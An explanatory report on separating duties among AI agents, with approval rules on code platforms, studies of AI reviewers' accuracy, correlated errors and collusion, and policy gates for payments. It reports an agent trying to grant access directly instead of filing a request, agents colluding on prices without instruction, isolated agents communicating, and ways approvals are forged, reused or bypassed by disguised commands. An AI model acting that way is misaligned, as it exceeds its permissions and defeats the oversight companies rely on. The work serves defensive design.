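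Even two very different models will approve a false invoice if both rely on the same false delivery record, just as Bybit's signers all relied on the same false screen. The paying agent needs information that the ordering agent cannot change, such as the warehouse's own count. On GitHub, the Copilot agent that writes code and the one that reviews it share one list of connections to outside tools and data. These connections are on by default for reviews, but administrators can switch them off.

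One person may still control both agents. If Nadia wrote the instructions for the ordering agent and the paying agent, and can change the permissions of both, the separation may catch an agent's mistakes but will not stop Nadia from stealing. Like the back-office clerk in Singapore who would have reported to Leeson, the agents answer to the person they are supposed to check. Giving the agents different owners guards against this and gives the company someone to hold responsible. Penalties and rewards can keep a human checker honest, but they give an agent little reason to refuse to take part in a theft, so they have to fall on the person who answers for the agent.

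### When an approval returns to its author

To prevent people from approving their own work, most systems compare the author's name with the approver's. With agents, a request can pass through two accounts under different names and still be approved by whoever made it.

Suppose the ordering agent needs a second agent's agreement to pay an invoice. It starts a copy of itself, tells the copy that the goods have arrived, and asks whether to pay. The copy has its own name in the log, but all its information about the order came from the agent requesting payment. Similarly, Kerviel's assistant passed Kerviel's own explanations to the staff who were checking his trades. To prevent this, the payment system should start the approving agent itself and give it the documents directly.

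An agent may also treat a statement about an approval as the approval itself, for example when it reads in an email that the finance director has agreed to a payment. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence an agent's decisions from the authority to permit something. They define an approval as an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer. The payment system should therefore check its own records for the finance director's approval, whatever the agent reports.

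Separation of duty can also fail when an agent uses an account with more permissions than the person making the request. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. Emily, an employee, asks the company's assistant for access to a customer dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, it can grant the access at once, and the log will show that an administrator granted it. Emily has in effect approved her own request. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that can be steered into misusing its permissions.

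Vuppala's team saw an agent attempt something similar in a test. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent was supposed to file an access request, but within seconds it tried to change the permission directly.

Vuppala recommends a design in which the agent has its own identity and can only file the request. A separate service grants access, reading the details from the approved record rather than from the agent. If Emily has to confirm something important, the system should ask for proof that the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint. Otherwise the agent could press the approve button itself.

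Giving the agent its own account creates a different problem. Suppose Nadia tells an agent to write a change to the payroll program, and the system records the agent as the author. Nadia can then approve the change as if it were somebody else's work, although she decided what it should do. GitHub dealt with the reverse problem before coding agents were common, when users could have an automated process give their own changes the required approval. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to prevent this but still allowed such approvals by default to avoid disrupting customers' existing processes.

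### Counting who has to take part

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much separation a system of agents enforces. It examines which groups of participants could bring about a particular outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project's folder, rather than relying on job titles and settings. A participant can be a person or an agent, as long as the system can tell who did what.

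Their example is a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, nobody in the system can pay the client. If the case handler can make payments directly, it can pay the client alone. If the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one, both must take part.

Chen and colleagues call each such group a minimal sufficient coalition. Its members can bring about the outcome together, but not if any one of them is missing. This excludes bystanders, such as a colleague who watches the case handler make a direct payment, because the payment would go through without the colleague.

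They derive three measures from these groups:

- System Authority is the share of a fixed list of outcomes that at least one group can bring about.
- Authority Separation is the size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, averaged over all achievable outcomes. A value of 1 means that one participant acting alone can bring about any of them.
- Principal Authority measures how much one participant can do. For each outcome, the participant scores 1/d, where d is the size of the smallest group that needs that participant, or zero if no group does. The scores are then averaged over the whole list.

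Li and colleagues start with the number k of people that a task should require, whereas Chen and colleagues start with a working system and find k for each outcome.

The measures distinguish two effects of adding an agent. Suppose agent A can make payments alone. If the company adds agent B, which can do the same, it has replicated the permission. A and B each score 1, and a payment still needs only one agent. If the company instead adds agent R, whose approval A now needs, it has separated the duty. A and R each score ½, and a payment needs both.

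If attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any one agent, independently of the others, adding B raises the risk of a false payment from 2% to about 4%, because either agent can then make a payment alone. Adding R lowers the risk to 0.04%, because payments then follow a two-person rule and attackers must take over both agents.

Agents can start more agents without limit, so a system may have infinitely many possible combinations of participants. Chen and colleagues proved that a finite number is enough to calculate the measures exactly, because agents with the same permissions form one class. With k classes, an auditor needs at most k + 1 representative situations for each outcome. (For individual agents' scores, this also assumes that every agent in a class can take part in groups of the same sizes.)

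#### Thirteen configurations of three tools

Chen and colleagues compiled a list of 599 outcomes involving files, networks, user accounts, databases, software releases and other things an agent might affect. They examined three tools whose agents write and run code: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They inspected each tool's source code and ran experiments in a simulated environment with made-up data. The 13 configurations are the tools' different modes, including Gemini CLI's modes with and without an extra review by a model.

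| Tool and mode | Achievable outcomes | Outcomes that need two or more participants | Average smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 279 | 1.47 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 279 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 473 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 541 | 2.84 |
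| Gemini, automatic editing | 552 | 382 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, automatic editing with model review | 552 | 541 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" | 552 | 7 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" with model review | 552 | 541 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, planning | 76 | 7 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, planning with model review | 76 | 65 | 1.95 |

Codex can bring about only two more outcomes with full access than in the two approval modes, 599 instead of 597. In the approval modes, 279 of the 597 outcomes (47%) need both the main agent and a reviewer, but with full access the main agent can bring about all 599 alone. This raises its Principal Authority from 0.764, which is (318 + 279/2)/599, to 1.

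In one approval mode, the reviewer is a model. It takes part in the 279 outcomes that need two participants, and it can bring about 134 others alone. It is therefore a necessary checker for the first group and an additional holder of the permission for the second. Codex's main agent can start more agents with the same permissions and approval settings, but however many it starts, 279 outcomes still need a reviewer and the other 318 do not.

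OpenCode has several agents with different roles but no separation between them. Its planning mode, meant for working out what to do before doing it, restricts the main agent's usual way of editing files but leaves other routes to the same results. Chen and colleagues found that the planning and building modes allow exactly the same 537 outcomes, and that a single agent can bring about each one. Helper agents in building mode, including one meant only to explore code, can each bring about all 537 alone.

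Gemini's planning mode reduces the outcomes from 552 to 76 because it removes the agent's access to the command line. Its model review removes no outcomes but adds a reviewer to almost all of them, leaving only 11 that one participant can bring about alone. In "Yolo" mode, which rarely asks the user for confirmation, the review reduces the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

These numbers measure what participants could do, not how likely they are to do it or how much harm would follow. Every outcome has the same weight, so a tool could score well by requiring approval for many trivial actions and none for the worst. The results apply only to particular versions of the tools. If the researchers missed a route to an outcome, the true separation may be lower than they measured, but not higher.

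For separation of duty, the method's most important limit is that it counts every reviewer as a full participant, however careful or independent. Codex scores 1.47 whether a person or a model approves its actions, and a model that shared all the main agent's faults would count as much as an experienced engineer. People can be poor reviewers too, and Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users accept most permission requests. The measure gives the number of participants an outcome requires, but the company still has to find out whether any of them would refuse.

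### Who may approve code that an agent wrote

Code-hosting services have had to turn these questions into rules. Programmers propose changes to a project's main branch through pull requests on GitHub and merge requests on GitLab. In the earlier software release, Nadia wrote a change and Omar approved it. Suppose Nadia instead asks an agent to write it.

GitLab treats Nadia as the author. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent's own account makes the change, but the merge request carries the name of the person who started the agent. GitLab reasons that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it. By default, GitLab does not let authors approve their own merge requests, so Nadia cannot approve this one, though she could if the agent's account were the author.

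Some projects also choose to exclude anyone who committed code to the change, meaning anyone who saved it in the project's history. For commits that the agent sends directly, GitLab therefore records the agent as the author and Nadia as the committer, which prevents her from approving the change in those projects.

The agent's access is limited in the same way. Its credential combines Nadia's identity with that of its own account, and the agent can reach only what both may reach. If Nadia has a senior role in the project and the agent's account has a junior one, the agent works with the junior role. Under this arrangement, Emily's assistant could not have granted her access unless she already had permission to grant it.

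The rule has gaps when nobody starts the agent by hand. When a GitLab automation runs on a schedule, the agent's account is both author and committer. The person who set up the schedule is recorded as neither, so the check on self-approval apparently would not stop that person from approving the result. Administrators can also exempt chosen automated accounts from approval rules, as GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes.

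GitHub reaches the same result for Nadia by a different method. It records Copilot as the author and Nadia as co-author, but does not count her approval. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that where a project requires approvals, another reviewer must approve the pull request. The Copilot agent that writes code cannot approve or merge a pull request, and a person must review its drafts. GitHub also closes the gap that GitLab leaves for automations, because it treats whoever created the automation as the author and does not let them approve the changes.

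GitHub has since allowed another agent to be the approver. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's reviews could count towards a project's required approvals. The feature is still a preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole company or for single projects, and can choose which files Copilot may approve. If anyone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses.

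A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The announcement about approvals does not settle whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the code. If it does, and the project requires only one approval, Nadia could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it and merge it herself without Omar ever seeing it.

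Copilot's approval would probably add little in that case, because by default the coding agent already sends its work to Copilot's reviewer and tries to fix any problems before it finishes. Copilot's reviewer also skips some kinds of files, including those that list the outside software a program uses, and a harmful addition to such a list could be as dangerous as harmful code.

A company that wants to use these approvals could limit them to files where a mistake is easy to undo, such as documentation. It should exclude files that contain the reviewer's own instructions and files that the reviewer skips. For everything else, it can require approval from a person other than Nadia. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* records a customer's request for a stricter rule, which would require two human approvals for code from an agent and one for code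 from a person. The rule is only a proposal, and the two people would have to examine different things to avoid relying on each other.

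## Whether one AI agent can check another

GitHub counts Copilot as a second participant when it approves a change that another agent wrote. The approval is useful only if the checker can tell good work from bad and does not share the maker's mistakes. An agent that approved code at random would be independent of the maker, but its approval would not show that the code was good. An excellent reviewer that shared a misunderstanding with the maker could catch other errors but would miss those the misunderstanding caused.

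### Telling good code from bad

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well coding agents do when nobody checks their work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, uses the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives 20 successive requests for changes to one project, and each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. Hidden tests from the project's developers determine whether it has met each request.

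The researchers also asked whether one model could check another's code. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired every wrong one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewers could write and run their own tests before deciding.

The AI reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models, including all four of Anthropic's, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. OpenAI's three models were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The reviewers rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 4–19% of pairs.

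Suppose a company has 1,000 changes to review and 100 of them are wrong. At the error rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured, four of the reviewers would give these results:

| Reviewer | Wrong changes stopped (of 100) | Correct changes rejected (of 900) | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 70 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 14 | 9.7% |
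| GPT-5.6 | 45 | 374 | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 526 | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra stops the largest number of wrong changes, but it rejects correct ones almost as often, so the code it accepts is hardly better than unreviewed code. Rejecting 58% of changes at random would work about as well.

The experiment may make the reviewers look worse than they would be on everyday work. Each wrong implementation came from an agent that had already submitted it as finished, so the reviewers saw only mistakes that the maker had missed. A language model wrote the requests from the hidden tests. Other models checked the wording but no person did, so some "wrong" code may be a fair reading of an unclear request. All the reviewers were models, so the results do not show whether people would do better.

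The agents did improve when something reliable told them they were wrong. Working alone, they completed 51% of the chains of 20 requests. When they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help. (The repairs had a cost, since they sometimes broke code that had worked before.)

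That message came from the hidden tests, so it was always right. Cuadron and Gupta also tried rejecting some correct work at random. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain. GPT-6 Astra rejects more than half of the correct code and accepts 40% of the wrong code, so it would probably be a poor replacement for the tests.

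### Making the same mistakes

A checker may solve the problem itself and compare answers. If the maker and the checker give different wrong answers, the disagreement exposes a problem, but if they give the same wrong answer, the checker approves it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

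Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A business that buys the two best models from different suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders marked a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake, so they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

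Later research has found similar overlap on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

This suggests that a company should not have several models vote on an answer. It could instead send the question to a person whenever any model disagrees with the others. An error would then get through only if all 15 models gave the same wrong answer, which could happen on at most 1.6% of those questions. But people might have to answer a great many questions.

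*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that a model's confidence would not expose these shared errors. On 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model both got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 times, both with high confidence.

Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer models might behave differently.

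*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between a copy of a model and a different model. Small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By a standard formula, averaging 30 answers from one model is equivalent to averaging about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging 30 from different models is equivalent to averaging about 1.65.

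Using a different model therefore helps, but much less than using an independent one. Errors in estimates are not the same as wrong approvals, but if the same correlations held for a maker and a checker that each fail 1% of the time, the earlier formula implies that a checker using the same model as the maker would miss about 91% of the maker's errors, and one using a different model would miss about 59%.

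Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more correlated than others, but the estimation study found no distinguishable difference for models from the same family. Buying from a second supplier may therefore matter less than it seems.

#### Favouring its own work

In BOBA-Bench, the three OpenAI models were much more lenient when checking their own code, although the researchers had removed anything that identified its author. Each accepted 68–82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations. This may be because a model tends to interpret an unclear request the same way when it writes code and when it checks it. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between their own code and others'.

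*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful favouritism of this kind when three models graded short answers in a test on early literacy. The researchers checked whether answers that only one model marked correct tended to come from that model's own company. However, all three models agreed on 92% of the English answers, which left little room for favouritism. Deciding whether a program does what somebody asked is also more open to interpretation than grading a short answer.

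### A different checker in a simulated hospital

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested AI models as checkers of paperwork instead of code. Six AI agents wrote records for invented patients. In some cases, one document contained misleading information, such as a letter that gave the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung. The researchers counted how often an agent recorded something false that could immediately affect a patient's care.

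| Safeguards | Episodes with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a model that checks each entry | 13.2% |

The checker was Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model from Google. It cut the rate of serious errors by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3), or about a fifth. About two thirds of the entries that the rules and the checker blocked were sound, but the agents could revise blocked entries and did not complete noticeably fewer tasks.

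Gemma-4-31B was also one of the six agents, so in those episodes the checker and the agent were the same model. Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two of the agents with a larger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker. Serious errors rose by 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 8.4. The new checker could therefore have helped more than the first did, or done considerable harm.

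This is also weak evidence about independence because only one of the two agents had been using its own model as a checker. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, already had a checker from a different company, so for that agent the change mainly tested whether a more capable checker would help.

The misleading documents may explain why it did not. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these episodes, whether or not they then made a serious error, and 58% of the false statements they wrote cited it. The checker could read the same documents as the agent, and a different model may find a misleading letter just as convincing. A checker that could telephone the hospital that sent the letter might do better than a larger model.

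### What the checker compares the work with

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that AI review of AI-written code is often circular. An agent turns a programmer's request into code. If the reviewer sees only the code, it can find where the code contradicts itself, but not where it consistently does something the programmer didn't want. This is Clark and Wilson's distinction between internal and external consistency. A different model is less likely to make the same mistakes, but it still has no record of what the programmer wanted.

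Zietsman tested this by planting one bug in each of five short functions and having Claude review each function five times. When the bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found them in every review. The circularity argument is therefore too strong for ordinary mistakes, because the reviewer can infer from general knowledge what the code should do.

The argument had more support when the code broke a professional convention. Four AI tools, based on models from three companies, reviewed a function that had swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini noticed the error. Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule in all five of its reviews. None of the four ever noticed a violation of a rule about medical billing codes. A second model therefore helps when it knows a convention that the first doesn't, but neither would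 know a company's unpublished rules. The experiments were small and used deliberately chosen bugs, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

Zietsman proposes writing the code's requirements as automated tests and using AI review only for problems that tests cannot catch. The tests caught every planted bug, but partly because whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

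BOBA-Bench shows why a written description may not be enough for one agent to check another's work. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a request. The tests failed 13–84% of the wrong implementations, but only 30–56% of the test sets accepted the real developers' correct code. The models often misunderstood the request. A message based on the developers' own tests, however, led to real improvement. Ideally, then, someone other than the maker should write the tests, and software should run them so that no model has to interpret the request again.

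Fixed rules also have limits. In the radiology experiment, they could check whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right patient, but not whether a plausible outside letter was true.

People who build agents seldom document how independent their checks are. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public sources on AI agents, 46 of them research papers and most of the rest technical documents and governance guidance. They looked for evidence that the checker was separate from the agent that did the work or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not by itself count as an independent check.

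| What the source describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| An independent check | 4 | 36 | 20 |

In two of the remaining three sources, the independent check was visibly missing, and in the third the question did not apply. More than four systems may have had independent checks, because a source can omit existing controls. The authors also chose sources rich in technical detail, and one person did most of the classification. Still, a company choosing an agent usually could not tell from such documents whether the agent's checker is independent.

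### Coordination without instructions

A maker and a checker might also begin to cooperate without being told to. The clearest evidence that AI agents can do something like this comes from economics. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The agents could not send messages, but each could see the other's past prices.

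The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. To find out why, the researchers replaced part of an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and its prices rose. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

This cooperation depends on the conditions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents held prices about 22% above the competitive level:

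| Change to the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One agent cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent has less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Five agents compete | 3% |
| One agent uses a smaller model | 21% |

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that the set-up affects prices. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that updated only every 25 or 50 rounds, from a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices when they faced agents like themselves. By contrast, *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that cooperation became more stable when researchers tuned the agents' instructions to increase profit.

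The pricing experiments are weak evidence of how often a maker and a checker would collude, because approving an invoice is different from setting a price. Two sellers both earn more when prices stay high, and if one cuts its price, the other can do the same in the next round. An approving agent gains nothing when a false invoice gets through. If it has no memory of earlier invoices, it also cannot return a favour or punish a maker that refuses to cooperate.

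Other research is closer to the work of a pipeline. *Colosseum* (2026) gave agents cooperative tasks and a secret message channel. Most of the models tended to collude without being told to, but agents often planned in their messages to collude and then chose other actions. Monitoring only the messages could therefore overestimate collusion. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

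A company could accidentally give its approving agent the same incentives as the sellers. Suppose it scores the ordering agent and the approving agent together on how many invoices they clear each week, and lets the approving agent remember its past dealings with the ordering agent. Both agents then score higher when the approving agent approves an invoice, and they deal with each other every day. The company should score the approving agent on whether its decisions turn out to be right, including its decisions on planted false invoices.

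## Enforcing separation in a pipeline of AI agents

A company that pays its suppliers through AI agents should not rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes, since the AI reviewers in BOBA-Bench were right only 53% of the time. Several systems from 2026 reduce this reliance by letting agents make judgments while a policy gate, which is ordinary software outside any model, allows or refuses actions by fixed rules.

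A model can infer that "ergonomic seating, 80 u." on an invoice means the 80 office chairs on an order, a match nobody would think to write a rule for. A gate can only compare things like account numbers and amounts, but a persuasive email does not change its result. The AI standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, includes policy enforcement that a model's output cannot bypass in its inventory of controls, and its appendix on AI-assisted coding bars agents from approving, signing or deploying anything they generated. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly tells designers of government systems to build in constraints so that agents cannot bypass approvals.

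### Four agents and a gate

Suppose Marlow Furniture sends a company an invoice for 80 chairs at $8,000. Four agents handle it, each with its own account and password:

| Agent | Task | What its account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Turn the invoice into a record with fixed fields | Read incoming invoices, create records |
| Matching | Compare the record with the order and the warehouse's count | Read those documents, record a match or a mismatch |
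| Approval | Decide whether the company should pay | Read all the documents, record an approval or a refusal |
| Payment | Choose the payment date | Ask the gate to pay |

None of these accounts can log in to the bank. Only the gate can, and it pays an invoice only if:

1. the request comes from an account with the payment role;
2. the record shows that three other agents entered, matched and approved the invoice;
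3. the approval names the same invoice, bank account and amount as the payment;
4. the approval has not expired and nobody has used it before;
5. the bank account is the one in the company's supplier directory, which no agent can edit;
6. a person has approved the same details, if the amount is above $10,000.

The requirement for three other agents applies Nash and Poland's label to agents instead of employees. The requirement has no effect while each agent has one fixed job. But if a company moves some agents from matching to approval when invoices pile up, the rule stops each of them from approving any invoice it matched earlier.

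The supplier directory stops a fraud that would get past all four agents. Someone posing as the supplier Marlow emails the company a copy of a genuine unpaid invoice and gives a new bank account. The intake agent copies the new account into the record. The order, delivery and price match, so the matching agent records a match and the approval agent approves. All three agents relied on the same email. The gate blocks the payment because the directory lists a different account. To change the directory, an employee has to telephone Marlow on a number the company already had, and a second employee has to approve the change.

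A person approves large payments because the company may never recover the money. In May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with five other agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the five, advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, people should approve high-impact actions. The gate also needs a limit on totals, or an agent could split a payment to stay below the threshold. For example, the gate could block payments to any supplier above a total of $25,000 a month unless a person approves them.

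### How much a gate stops

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured a design of this kind on an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out what the gate allowed, and an auditor later reviews the log. Jing wrote 313 test cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous actions and dangerous actions in disguise. Of the disguised actions, 117 could run on the test computer:

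| Set-up | Disguised actions that got through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 115 | 98.3% |
| A simple gate checks the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full design | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full design, and the operating system confines the agent | 9 | 7.7% |

The simple gate stopped 64 of these actions, and the rest of the design stopped another 15. Confinement, in which the operating system lets the agent change files only in its own working area, then stopped 27 more. Unlike the gate, it limits what a command can reach, however the agent words it. In the payment pipeline, the equivalent is a network that lets only the gate's computer connect to the bank. If the payment agent could also log in to the bank's website, it could bypass even a perfect gate.

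The 7.7% comes partly from Jing's simplified model of how the operating system behaves. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised actions on the real system, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The model had predicted none of those five, so the similar percentages support it less than they appear to. The evidence that confinement matters is stronger. Jing ran 88 of the disguised actions both with and without it, and 45 were refused with confinement on but went ahead with it off, while none did the reverse.

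Confinement also led the system to refuse 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), none of which the gate refused. In most of these cases, the gate's list of permitted places was longer than the operating system's, so the gate approved the task and the operating system then blocked it. A company could avoid many such refusals by making the two lists match.

#### Telling a model to ask first

The simpler approach of telling a model to get approval before doing anything dangerous failed in most of Jing's trials. Jing gave three models this instruction and showed each of them 59 disguised actions, five times each. Claude Opus 5 let through 90%, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

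In these figures, Jing counted a request for approval as if the action had gone ahead, assuming that an agent with nobody watching would approve its own request, so a model that obeyed the instruction and asked for approval counted as letting the action through. Jing counted the gate's requests the same way, so the gate's figures are also pessimistic for a company whose employees answer requests, or whose system treats silence as a refusal, as Jing's system does.

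The same convention makes the models look better on harmless tasks. They appeared to block at most 3% of these tasks, but the DeepSeek model asked for confirmation in 63% of its answers about them. An employee who had to answer that many requests would probably stop reading them.

The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, all five answers to the same case agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, although Jing had set the models to vary as little as possible. A gate always gives the same answer to the same request, and it costs almost nothing to run, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

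### One approval for one payment

The gate should check payment amounts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a stranger asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for cryptocurrency worth about $320. The agent sent all the tokens it held, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A gate that compared the payment with an approved amount would have refused it, without having to determine whether the agent had made a mistake or been tricked.

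*Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol for such checks and describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month on cloud services. The agent's ordinary login lets it review invoices and propose payments, but the payment service does not accept that login as permission to pay. When the agent proposes a payment of $3,800, software checks the exact transaction and sets aside part of the monthly allowance. It then issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. If a payment file needs two approvers, the software issues the credential only after both have approved the identical file.

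A computer can tell whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a single character. Jing's first version hashed only the description of the task, so an agent could get approval for one file and then run a different one under the same description. Two of seven tests of this weakness deleted a decoy file, and none did after Jing tied approval to the file's exact contents. In a wider set of 31 tests of tampering with approvals, a final check just before execution raised the share that the system blocked from 61% to 90%.

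Approvals must also expire after one use. Otherwise the payment agent could pay Marlow's $8,000 invoice twice, with every detail correct both times. At first Jing's system blocked only 78% of attempts to reuse an approval, but it blocked all of them once Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Jing found four faults in the system, including these two, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. A company could test its own gate by trying to reuse an approval for a $1 payment to an account it owns.

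All this relies on a complete record of who did what. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, about 10% of the entries disappeared, and with eight programs 31% did. In the payment pipeline, a missing entry could let an agent approve an invoice it had matched, or let someone use an approval twice. Jing stopped the losses by having the programs take turns, which made each entry about 4.5 times slower to write.

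#### Exact but out of date

An approval with the right supplier and amount can still be wrong by the time the payment goes out. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that the Agent Payments Protocol, a system for payments by AI agents, gives its approvals an expiry time and a digital signature. The expiry time helps only if the payment details do not change before then.

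*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case like the following. On Friday a finance manager approves four payments for an agent to make over the weekend, one of $12,000 and three of $4,000. Any supplier might change its bank account in the meantime, so the manager also approves one alternative account for each supplier, but allows the agent to use at most one of these alternatives. Only the supplier owed $12,000 changes its account.

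Suppose an attacker takes over the payment agent while the gate cannot yet tell which accounts are current. The gate might enforce the manager's rule by limiting the total sent to alternative accounts. That limit must be at least $12,000, or the largest payment could never go to an alternative account. The attacker can then send $12,000 to the first supplier's old account and the three $4,000 payments to alternative accounts that nobody needed, misdirecting all $24,000. If the gate instead allows only one payment to an alternative account, the attacker can misdirect at most $16,000, the $12,000 payment and one of the $4,000 payments.

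Zheng and colleagues proved that no rule with the same information can do better than $16,000. If the second supplier had been the one to change its account, these payments would have been correct, so a gate that refused them would sometimes refuse honest work. The choice of limit often matters less than it does here. In Zheng and colleagues' simulated batches, counting changed payments instead of adding up their amounts cut the worst loss by about 3% to 17%.

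The loss falls to zero if the gate can check which details are current before it pays. The company should therefore have the gate look up Marlow's account in the directory just before each payment. If the directory is unavailable, the gate should hold any payment that can wait until it is back.

### When someone takes over the approving agent

A gate is most useful when the agent meant to refuse bad requests approves everything. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) created this situation in a pipeline with four roles, described in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A supervisor passes each task along, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or refuses, and an executor acts on a database of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe.

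The researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. AuthorityLens would still have counted this validator as a full participant. With no other check, the executor carried out all 24 unsafe tasks in each of three runs. When the researchers made the executor require a signed approval for the specific task and look up the action in a separate policy, it carried out none of the unsafe tasks, although the validator was still approving everything.

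Each check was tested alone, in a single run, to find out which one was responsible. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task. The signed approval alone stopped none, because the attacker held the signing key and could sign anything. A signature can still be useful against an attacker without the key, which this test did not cover, but it shows only who approved an action, not whether the rules permit it.

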